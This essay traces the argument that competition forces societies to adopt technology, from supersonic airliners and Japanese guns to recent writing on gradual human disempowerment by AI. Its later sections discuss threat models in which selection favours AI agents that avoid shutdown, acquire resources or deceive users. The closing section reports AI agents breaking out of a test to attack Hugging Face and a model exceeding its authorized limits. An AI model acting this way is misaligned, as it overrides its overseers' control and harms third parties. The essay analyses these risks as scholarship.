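Goldwater, a Republican senator, made a prediction close to the four premises in 1971, when he defended the American supersonic airliner and said that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airframes. President Kennedy had announced the airliner in June 1963, after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. American Heritage (2000) recounts that the government chose a Boeing design with swinging wings, but Boeing had to abandon the wings 22 months later because they made the aircraft too heavy. That put the American plane about six years behind Concorde, on which 16 airlines held options. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it.

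Congress gave up a good deal when it cancelled the supersonic airliner. *Supersonic flight*, a 1971 newspaper article, put spending to that point at about $860 million and the total after settling the contracts at about $1.1 billion. According to HistoryLink, the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs. HistoryNet describes a last attempt to save the project that May, when supporters pointed out that 26 airlines still had orders for 122 aircraft. The Senate rejected it 58 to 39, after a debate mostly about whether the airliner made economic sense.

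Goldwater was wrong. Concorde burned more fuel than the Boeing 747 but held about 100 passengers to the 747's maximum of 452, so it used more than four times as much fuel per seat. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in 1973, and only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service. American companies kept their lead for three decades, until Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, with ordinary subsonic jets. The refusal has also lasted, as National Security Journal's *At 2,071 MPH, Boeing's 2707 Was Faster and Bigger Than Concorde* notes that 55 years later no American supersonic airliner has entered service.

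The argument from competition failed for supersonic airliners because they gave no decisive advantage. Airlines competed mainly on the cost of a seat, and flying faster made each seat more expensive. The United States also weakened its rivals' position by banning civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. A ban by a small country with few air routes could hardly have had the same effect. But Ellul could reply, as he could about Concorde's retirement, that the faster aeroplane was the less efficient one.

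Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, but President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, the date of the decision memorandum in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. The United States then destroyed its stocks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to persuade them, misleadingly, that such weapons were of little use. He was also facing criticism for spraying herbicides in Vietnam.

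In 1972 governments signed a convention against developing or producing biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three custodians, secretly expanded its own programme, according to a chapter by the journalist David Hoffman excerpted in *Dead Hand* (vipulmb, 2012). The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

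The premise that rivals can't bind each other was true here, at least of the Soviet Union, but the United States still didn't have to keep its biological weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that if anyone used germs against the country, it would answer with nuclear weapons. Because the Americans already had this deterrent, Soviet cheating gave Moscow no decisive advantage, and the United States could give up biological weapons even though its main rival didn't. It relied on another terrible weapon to do so, however, and a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have taken a greater risk.

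### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Japan was long the favourite example of a society that refused a military technology. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making and improving them. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that after 1637 the Japanese abandoned firearms for more than two hundred years and returned to the sword. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin wanted to show readers living with nuclear weapons that a society could give up a weapon. He also thought the episode proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilized life. Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, enjoyed the story but couldn't see how it proved this at all.

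Japanese historians have since shown that the story is largely wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, collects their evidence. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors owned 200. In 1745 the 955 households of one mountain district had 436 guns for hunting, and by 1836 they had 586. The shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603, restricted weapons mainly to keep villagers from wearing swords and looking like warriors. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

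The Japanese largely gave up shooting at one another. The historian Conrad Totman, quoted by lupusyonderboy (2021) in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended". The shogunate had defeated or subdued every rival lord and restricted contact with foreigners, so nobody inside or outside the country threatened its survival for two centuries. It could also punish people who broke the peace. In 1610 it forbade villagers to use guns, bows or spears in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that did.

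Fear wasn't the only reason for restraint, though. Enomoto reports that lords and villagers informally agreed not to fire on each other. Lords who broke the agreement risked losing legitimacy with the villagers, and villagers who took guns to a protest fired them only as signals. The Amakusa uprising was a rare exception. Two groups with opposed interests thus restrained each other without a written agreement, while keeping their guns.

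Perrin's case therefore shows how much the argument depends on a country having rivals, not that a country can refuse an effective weapon while its rivals use it. Japan's long peace left its soldiers still carrying an old type of matchlock when American warships arrived in 1853. Western governments made Japan sign unequal treaties, and it didn't recover full control of its tariffs until 1911. But it had time to rearm, and in 1905 it defeated Russia.

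### Competition as selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the argument from rivalry a more careful form in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss views they dislike, and proposed that it refer to claims that put more emphasis on technology's tendency to develop autonomously and shape society. In his view, these claims and the opposite ones, that people shape technology to suit their purposes, may each be valid under particular conditions, most prominently the scale of analysis. Someone studying bicycle makers in the 1880s sees groups disagreeing about a design, while someone comparing the world's armies in 1500 and 1900 sees that nearly all of them took up firearms.

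Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern by what he calls military-economic adaptationism, the theory that economic and military competition constrains technology and society to particular paths. Societies organize their work and armies differently. Those whose arrangements produce more wealth or military power tend to expand, and the rest imitate them or lose land and markets to them. Over time the surviving arrangements come to resemble one another, even if nobody intended it. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a wider theory of selection, in which pressures other than war and trade can also decide which arrangements last.

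Competitive selection gives Ellul a mechanism that doesn't require technique to have aims of its own, but it explains less than he claimed. Selection can reduce the number of societies that refuse a technology without taking away anyone's ability to refuse it, just as most new restaurants close although nobody forced their owners to cook as they did. It predicts results over many groups and long periods, so we can infer little from it about what one government must do in a given year.

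Competition explains the adoption of technology only to the extent that war and trade decide which groups survive. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, don't own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid. They have still grown from a few thousand people in 1900 to about 400,000, because they have large families and most of their children stay. They compete with their neighbours to sell furniture and farm produce, but the American army defends their land, and their numbers depend more on these family patterns than on output per worker.

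### When each premise is true

The race to build battleships before the First World War is a better test than any of these refusals because it nearly satisfied all four premises. Rivals compete for survival when a loser can't recover and nobody else will protect it. In 1906 Britain imported more than half of its food, and its leaders believed that losing control of the sea could mean starvation. Most firms risk less. When one fails, its shareholders lose their investment and its employees have to look for other jobs, which can be a disaster for them but is seldom as final as conquest.

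A technology gives a decisive advantage when it improves the means by which rivals compete and those who refuse it have no substitute. In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns where most had four. Older ships could neither match her nor outrun her, so any government that wanted a fleet able to fight the British in open battle had to build something similar. Yet Germany turned out to have a substitute in its submarines, which came much closer to cutting off Britain's food in 1917 than its expensive battleships ever did.

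Those who refuse a technology lose before they can respond if the leader's advantage grows faster than they can copy it, or if the leader attacks while ahead. Germany's first battleship of the *Dreadnought* type entered service in October 1909, less than three years after the *Dreadnought* itself. Britain did not attack in the meantime. Admiral John Fisher, the *Dreadnought*'s chief promoter, had earlier suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour, and King Edward VII told him he must be mad.

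Rivals can't hold each other to an agreement when cheating is easy to hide or nobody will punish it. Whether they can depends on the technology as well as on the governments. Scientists can grow anthrax in a closed building, but a battleship took years to build in a dockyard that foreign attachés could watch. Germany rejected Winston Churchill's proposals for a pause in battleship building before the First World War, but in 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped their battleship fleets. It held until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936.

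Japan's leaders withdrew because they believed bigger battleships would be decisive against a richer enemy. The following year they began the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship anyone had built, and in April 1945 American carrier aircraft sank her in about two hours. A government can enter a race because it believes a technology is decisive, even if that belief is false.

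## How the argument entered writing about computers and AI

Writers about computers raised the further possibility that people might delegate decisions, and not only tasks, to a machine. The admirals who ordered dreadnoughts, by contrast, still decided when to open fire.

The English novelist Samuel Butler linked machines to rivalry long before Ellul did. Butler had read Darwin closely, and in *Erewhon* (1872) he invented a professor who warns that machines are evolving. The professor says that machines can't struggle with one another as animals do, so people do it for them, and anyone who stops improving his machines is "left behind in the race of competition" and may die as a result. He persuades his country to destroy every machine less than 271 years old. The country can do this because it is hidden behind mountains and has no rivals.

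A writer on AI who sounds like Ellul may have taken the idea from Butler or Darwin, or arrived at it independently. Establishing a link to Ellul requires evidence beyond similarity, such as a citation, letter or acknowledgement.

### Wiener and machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took his warning from Butler. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) mentions neither Ellul nor Mumford. Wiener objected to the common belief that a machine can only do what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control. An IBM program learned checkers by adjusting the weight it gave each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it.

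Wiener's argument applies even to machines no cleverer than their makers. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, so they need to understand what is happening while they can still act. A learning machine reaches its results by steps that its designer no longer follows. If it also works faster than people can read its results, they may learn too late that they should have turned it off. Wiener compared people in this position to a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall.

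On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $440 million.

Wiener also worried that a machine would pursue its goal to the letter. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner set the wrong goal and then didn't check the results, though he had plenty of time to do so, so the machine's speed was not the problem. The danger is greater when a machine has the wrong goal and also acts too fast for people to check it, as in Wiener's example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those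 rules at the cost of the country's survival.

He thought governments would quite likely use learning machines in this way, but he did not argue that their rivals would force them to. He objected to scientists' "naive assumption" that the faster people use new powers, the better.

Mumford read Wiener, and in *The Pentagon of Power*, according to Loeb, he praised Wiener's concern for human autonomy. In this case, ideas from computing influenced the critics of technology. AI researchers have mostly taken up Wiener's worry that a machine will pursue its goals too literally. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine.

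### Weizenbaum, who read the critics

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, is the best-documented link between the critics and computing. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements into questions. He regarded it as a solution to a limited problem in handling language. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that he was astounded when others hailed it as a step towards electronic psychotherapy for people who couldn't get a human therapist.

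Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, cited both Wiener's paper and *The Pentagon of Power*. From Mumford he took the idea that a myth of the machine had entered people's thinking, so that they ask how to make a large data bank safe before they ask whether they need it. From Wiener he took the point that people may understand their machines too late, and he thought this had already happened. Teams of programmers spent years on the Pentagon's war games and on the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, and most of the programmers had left by the time these were in use. Officials then made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could safely change the rules because an alteration might stop the whole system from working.

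Weizenbaum's claim that computer systems few people understand cannot be changed was too strong. Before 2000, firms and governments corrected old programs that stored years as two digits, many of them written by people who had long since retired. The work cost an estimated several hundred billion dollars, yet hardly anyone proposed doing without the systems, which supports his view that societies had come to depend on them.

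Weizenbaum was harshest about the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", which is the argument from competition as one engineer might use it. He called it thoroughly immoral. Wiener had refused such an excuse in 1947, when he published a letter declining to give an engineer a wartime paper that could help to guide missiles, though other people went on to build them. Weizenbaum was right that engineers remain responsible for their own part, but his moral objection doesn't show that no one else will do the work.

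In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum named Ellul and Mumford among the thinkers who had expressed grave concern about the march of science and technology, along with Hannah Arendt, Theodore Roszak and others. He also named Max Horkheimer and Erich Fromm, who had belonged to Marcuse's Frankfurt School. Mumford read the whole manuscript, and Loeb uses Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford to argue that Weizenbaum was part of a community of critics rather than a lone prophet. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", accused Weizenbaum of having learned his style from Mumford, and the accusation delighted Weizenbaum.

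The book's main rule about delegation is that people shouldn't give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make a computer wise. Weizenbaum meant this as a moral limit, so a computer that did such a task well would not have changed his mind. He called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". Although he cited Ellul, he rejected the conclusion that readers most often drew from Ellul's work, that societies cannot refuse a technology.

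### Just in time for what?

Weizenbaum considered an argument based on rivalry. Defenders of the computer claimed that it had arrived "just in time" for tasks that had outgrown human organizations. *computer power conserves power* (2021), a blog essay on Weizenbaum's book, reproduces one version, in which people could not pass information to one another fast enough for modern air warfare, whatever the advantages of human judgment.

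Weizenbaum replied that the armed forces could have stopped making decisions of that kind, or reorganized so that smaller units close to the events made them. Instead, the computer let them keep central planning and command. He thought it had arrived in time to save institutions that people might otherwise have had to change.

His reply works badly for air defence. A bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so a crew that detects it 200 kilometres away has about 13 minutes. A smaller unit would save some time passing messages, but the bomber would be just as fast, and there could be no defence without the decision.

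In an interview with ben-Aaron, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), Weizenbaum called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". His example was banking, where he had worked on an early computerized system before he came to MIT. American banks faced a rapidly growing number of cheques in the 1950s. Without computers, he thought, they might have had to decentralize, which would have been a social invention instead of a technical one.

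Perhaps banks would have reorganized their clerks instead of using computers, but Weizenbaum was describing a choice for banks as a whole. Once one large bank had a machine that could sort and post cheques cheaply, a bank that reorganized its clerks instead would have had to compete with it. Angus also noted that Weizenbaum traced the overvaluing of computers to human decisions but did not explain why people made them. Angus looked to the Frankfurt School, which explained the rule of calculation by the dominance of exchange in capitalist society. Another possible answer was Ellul's argument that rivals defeat whoever refuses a technique, and Weizenbaum knew Ellul's work.

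Weizenbaum also connected the critics with younger people at MIT. Winner, a colleague there, thanks him in *Autonomous Technology* for comments on drafts. Three years later Weizenbaum supervised a master's thesis in computer science, Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which opens with a long quotation from Winner about people who must take on faith the systems they live among, and also cites Ellul. Rosenberg improved on Weizenbaum in one respect, by arguing that no system is incomprehensible in itself, only to somebody for some purpose. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. Anyone who claims that nobody understands a system should therefore say for what purpose.

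### From Ellul to Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy

The other documented line of influence from Ellul runs through Theodore Kaczynski, who had taught mathematics at Berkeley. He mailed or planted sixteen bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* printed his manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", after he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it.

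Kaczynski later recalled that when he first read *The Technological Society*, he was delighted to find someone saying what he had already been thinking. In 2021 the political theorist Sean Fleming used Kaczynski's papers to show how much Ellul had influenced him, along with the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. The manifesto repeats Ellul's monism, the claim that nobody can keep only the good parts of technology. Like Ellul, Kaczynski thought the system changes people to suit its needs.

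In the manifesto's passage on intelligent machines, Kaczynski considered what would happen if computer scientists built machines that do everything better than people can. He expected people to let the machines make more and more decisions because those decisions brought better results, without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for any human being to make, and people would depend on the machines so completely that "turning them off would amount to suicide". If people instead kept control, he expected a small elite to hold it and to have no further need of everyone else.

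Kaczynski's argument that better results lead people to depend on machines does not rely on competition. It is closer to Ellul's automatism, where people simply take the better method, than to Ellul's argument that those who refuse are defeated. Kaczynski wrote that people might "drift" into this position, which sounds like Winner, but the word is too common to show that Kaczynski had read him. Competition has a much larger part in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, which Kaczynski wrote in prison. In that book, he argued that natural selection favours organizations that pursue power in the short term, whatever happens later.

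Ellul died in May 1994, before the manifesto appeared. He shared almost none of the conclusions Kaczynski drew from his work. In *Violence* (1969) he argued that violence belongs to the realm of necessity, from which people ought to free themselves. It breeds more violence, he wrote, and those who use it always try to justify it. Kaczynski wanted a revolution to bring down the industrial system and took wild nature as his ideal. Ellul wrote in his 1964 foreword that the task was to transcend technique by an act of freedom, not to get rid of it, and he admitted that he didn't yet know how.

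Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to intelligent machines, quoted Kaczynski's passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named him only afterwards. Kurzweil took the argument seriously but thought there were too many people and too little nature left for anyone to go back. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage there and reproduced it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought that they didn't refute his reasoning.

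Kaczynski hadn't named Ellul in the passage, and by this stage its connection with Ellul was lost. Joy took his argument about competition from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he quoted. Moravec reasoned from biology that species rarely survive an encounter with superior competitors, and expected robot industries to bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford them. Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as one precedent.

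### What recent writers on AI owe to the critics

Dan Hendrycks's "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), the best-known recent paper on competitive pressure, is closer to Moravec's reasoning than to Ellul's. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the conditions under which evolution by natural selection occurs and applies them to AI systems that firms and armies select. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence as institutions stop needing their work and cooperation. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Both papers resemble Ellul and Winner in places, but the closer parallels with Moravec and the work on oil states make that resemblance alone poor evidence of influence.

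Allan Dafoe is a more definite link. His 2015 article on technological determinism, part of the debate that Ellul and Winner helped to start, proposed military and economic rivalry as the mechanism behind determinism. He then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and his 2018 research agenda for the centre listed the erosion of human values by such competition as one of the extreme risks of AI.

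*Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (*Technology and Society*, 2026) recommends starting again from Winner's work. It criticizes the American senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in October 2025 that AI could wipe out the working class, for describing AI as an independent force acting on people. The criticism seems unfair. Sanders does take the determinist view that AI will transform society, but he blames a small number of billionaires for its direction, and he evidently thinks government can act, since he proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

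Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) is about what Weizenbaum saw in ELIZA that matters for today's chatbots. People who confide in a chatbot aren't afraid of falling behind a rival, so their case has more to do with Mumford's magnificent bribe than with competition. In "The future of AI is already written" (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, cited simultaneous inventions as evidence that nobody steers technology, as Ellul had, but they welcomed the result.

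The 2026 article in Technology and Society also discusses rivalry, using the example of the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. The letter helped to start the American effort to beat Germany to the bomb, though Germany never mounted a sustained effort of its own. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up, and he left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

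## The older claim compared with arguments about delegating decisions to AI

Ellul and recent writers on AI both argue that rivals defeat whoever refuses a technology, but they disagree about whether the system will go on needing people. The AI writers worry that competition will lead firms and governments to hand their decisions to AI systems, and that people won't be able to take them back. The physicists who stayed on the bomb project after Germany surrendered, by contrast, were still making their own decisions.

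### The argument in four steps

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a story of how people might come to delegate, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain what might follow. Together they give an argument with four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do more and more of people's work, including making decisions, and do it more cheaply or faster.
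2. Firms and states that keep people in their decisions lose ground to rivals that don't.
3. Institutions stop depending on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
4. Institutions that don't depend on people stop serving them, and people have lost the means to change this.

In Hendrycks's story, which he calls speculative, a company first uses AI for emails and advertisements, and its staff check the output carefully. After they find nothing to correct for months or years, managers drop the checks to save money. Later they give the system vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist, he writes, "will simply be outcompeted".

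Managers could drop checks in this way even when the checks are worth keeping. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 large decisions a year with an AI system, and about one in 100,000 is a mistake that costs $10 million. A person who reviewed every decision would catch half of these mistakes, which saves an average of $50 per decision, so reviews that cost $20 each are worth paying for. But the firm would expect such a mistake only about once a century, and its records would almost certainly show that the reviewer had never caught one. A rival without a reviewer saves $20,000 a year and looks better managed in nearly every year.

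Hendrycks also expects natural selection to keep the process going. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions because developers build different ones, base new ones on old ones, and sell some more widely than others. He expects the agents that spread best to have weaker constraints, because an agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught.

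Competition doesn't always reward delegation, as Knight Capital's losses from its trading software showed. The law can also stop companies from competing by delegating more. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a typical flight, but regulators still require two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by carrying only one. Governments have no regulator above them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to delegate parts of defence, economic planning and regulation for fear of falling behind one another. They warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

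They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without people. The second reason is the most original part of their paper. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. A government also needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did the work of all these people, a government could neglect them with much less harm to itself. Some people might still live comfortably while having less and less say. In the worst case, as in Moravec's forecast, people couldn't afford necessities.

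Kulveit and colleagues admit that this protection is hard to recognize because nobody has seen it missing. They therefore rely on comparisons, above all with governments that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it struck oil in 1969 and has remained thoroughly democratic, but it was already a democracy and never stopped taxing its citizens. Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument, because most no longer work, yet many rich countries spend more on pensions than on schools. But pensioners' votes count because officials and police officers uphold election results, and AI might replace those officials and officers.

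### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay posted online, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would then go to the machines' owners. It therefore predicts that a few people will gain extreme power, unless AI systems pursue goals that their owners don't share. It argues that there is no reason for the leaders of the United States, China and a handful of companies to compete until they lose control themselves, since truthful AI advisers could warn them and there are few enough leaders to make a deal.

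The essay compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Suppose each side gets 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A side that races while the other holds back gets 5 points that year, and after that both race. If a government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is better whenever *d* is more than one half, so even a fairly impatient government should keep the deal.

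That result assumes that the cheated side can catch up the following year. If a year's head start in AI gave a permanent advantage, the cheater would collect 5 points every year, and no amount of patience would make restraint the better choice. The objection is convincing only if a lead in AI is temporary, which nobody has established.

Even a few rivals may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from restraint. In 1922 Japan wanted a battleship fleet 70 percent as large as the American one and settled for 60 percent, and resentment of that ratio was one reason it later left the treaty.

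Another reply is that leaders can keep their formal power while losing their real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no say in what it collects. But British kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it, lost, and was beheaded in 1649. The comparison shows that formal power can outlast real power, but gives little reason to think that rulers would lose real power without noticing.

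*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A shop owner, for example, can hire a manager and later dismiss her. On this view, permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it, which is a much stricter standard than falling behind a rival.

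*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why people might lose those means. Each time an institution bypasses its human officials, those officials lose some of the skill and standing they would need to contest a later decision. The American nuclear weapons programme lost the ability to make Fogbank in a similar way, but no opponent was trying to stop it from recovering the skill.

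*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It notes that such accounts assume AI systems will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stopped at systems that help people but can't replace them, institutions would still need people, and the argument would fail at its second step.

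That intermediate stage may come first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. An accountant who refuses AI may then lose her clients to one who uses it, even though both firms still need an accountant. This closely resembles Ellul's account of the craftsman and the factory.

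*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual process would let people notice problems and deal with them as they appeared. It adds that handing decisions to AI could benefit people if the AI served their interests, because people often decide badly. The first argument is only partly reassuring because, as with the Skolts' snowmobiles, the people who gain most from a change may oppose any limit by the time the harm is visible.

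### How much the older critics anticipated

The older critics and the recent writers differ on what selects a technology, what enforces the selection, who loses the ability to choose, and what can be done about it.

| | What selects | What enforces it | Who loses the choice | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul | Calculated efficiency | Defeat by rivals, and the state | Nearly everyone, ministers included | An act of freedom, probably religious |
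| Mumford | Appetite for power and a shared myth | Comforts, and governments' use of enemies | People who accept the comforts | Withdrawal and smaller-scale technics |
| Winner | Many small adaptations | The needs of systems already in use | Most people, and officials who depend on the systems | Disconnecting systems to learn from them |
| Marcuse | The interests of dominant groups | High living standards, and fear of an enemy | Workers and consumers | Rebuilding machinery for other ends |
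| Hendrycks | Success in spreading among users | Loss of business or power to rivals | Human overseers, then everyone | Safer AI motives, constraints and cooperation |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Lower cost and greater speed | Rivalry between firms and between states | Nearly everyone, perhaps even rulers | Oversight rules, taxes and international agreement |

Hendrycks's sentence about resisters closely resembles Ellul's argument in *The Technological Society* that the better method wins, those who refuse it lose, and the person nominally in charge only approves the result. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. This scenario recalls Ellul's ministers with one reasonable option and the computer in his MacArthur story.

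Ellul thought technique would always need people, and he objected that it shapes them to suit it. Kulveit and colleagues instead fear that people will stop being needed, because being needed protects them. Workers whom a factory needs, for example, can go on strike.

Mumford came closer to them here, since his view that automation frees the megamachine from disobedient people makes up almost all of the third step. Kaczynski's scenario of an elite that no longer needs everyone else belongs to the fourth step.

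Ellul's technique has no aims of its own, but AI agents can pursue goals in a practical sense, since people give them goals and they choose steps to reach them. Hendrycks expects agents that avoid shutdown, acquire resources or deceive their users to spread more widely than others. He stresses that this requires no selfish intention, just as a parasite takes over its host without planning to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power.

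But people will do much of the selecting. After thousands of years of breeding by farmers, cattle are far more docile than the wild aurochs they descend from. Customers might similarly favour AI systems that obey them. Hendrycks answers that a system can also succeed by merely appearing useful. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Buyers and regulators had been selecting for good test results, which were easier to achieve than a clean engine.

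Mumford's and Winner's arguments do not depend on competition, and neither does some recent work on AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals and a correctly specified goal of human welfare could still find it worthwhile to leave people's authority in place but deprive it of any effect. The argument is theoretical and concerns one idealized agent, so it provides little evidence of how likely this outcome is. But if it is sound, an agreement between rivals would not be enough to keep people in control, which also follows from Winner's account of drift.

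Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on causes of this kind. They expect people to turn to AI companions for patience and affection that are hard to get from other people. As more of culture passes through AI, staying out would mean losing touch with friends and events. The attraction is close to Mumford's magnificent bribe, and the threat of losing touch is close to what Loeb calls blackmail. They also write that human influence could disappear through the cumulative effect of many small shifts, which describes drift without using the word.

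Technology and Society quotes a later essay in which Winner describes the popular belief that people "must scramble to catch up" with technical developments that nobody can really deliberate about. This belief can be self-fulfilling, because an official who is sure that rivals will delegate decisions to AI has a reason to delegate first, whether or not the rivals would have done so.

The earlier critics anticipated most of the conclusion, and Ellul anticipated almost all of the argument from rivalry. The newer writers explain better when that argument would fail. Hendrycks names three conditions for selection and concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. Ellul thought only a devastating war, a change of heart or an act of God could alter the course he described.

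The newer argument can also be tested. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. If AI came to make most such decisions while labour's share stayed near 60 percent for decades, that would cast serious doubt on their account of dependence. Ellul avoided statistics and proposed no comparable test.

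### What companies and governments did in 2026

Of the AI companies and governments that had to decide publicly in 2026 whether to slow down, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provides the clearest evidence of a compulsion to continue. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported in February that the company had dropped this promise in a rewrite of the policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

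A company that makes its own restraint depend on its lead accepts Ellul's dilemma in writing. But the change shows only what its managers believed they would lose by pausing. They may have been sincere and still mistaken, as Japan's leaders were about battleships.

The American government also declined to slow down. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (CBS News, 2026) quoted President Trump in September as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Because he didn't want to slow down, his refusal doesn't show whether he could have done so.

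The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November (Amodei, 2026). One of his reasons is rivalry, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. Someone who holds all three views would probably keep building AI even without a rival.

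OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did stop some of its work. In July its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what the company called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

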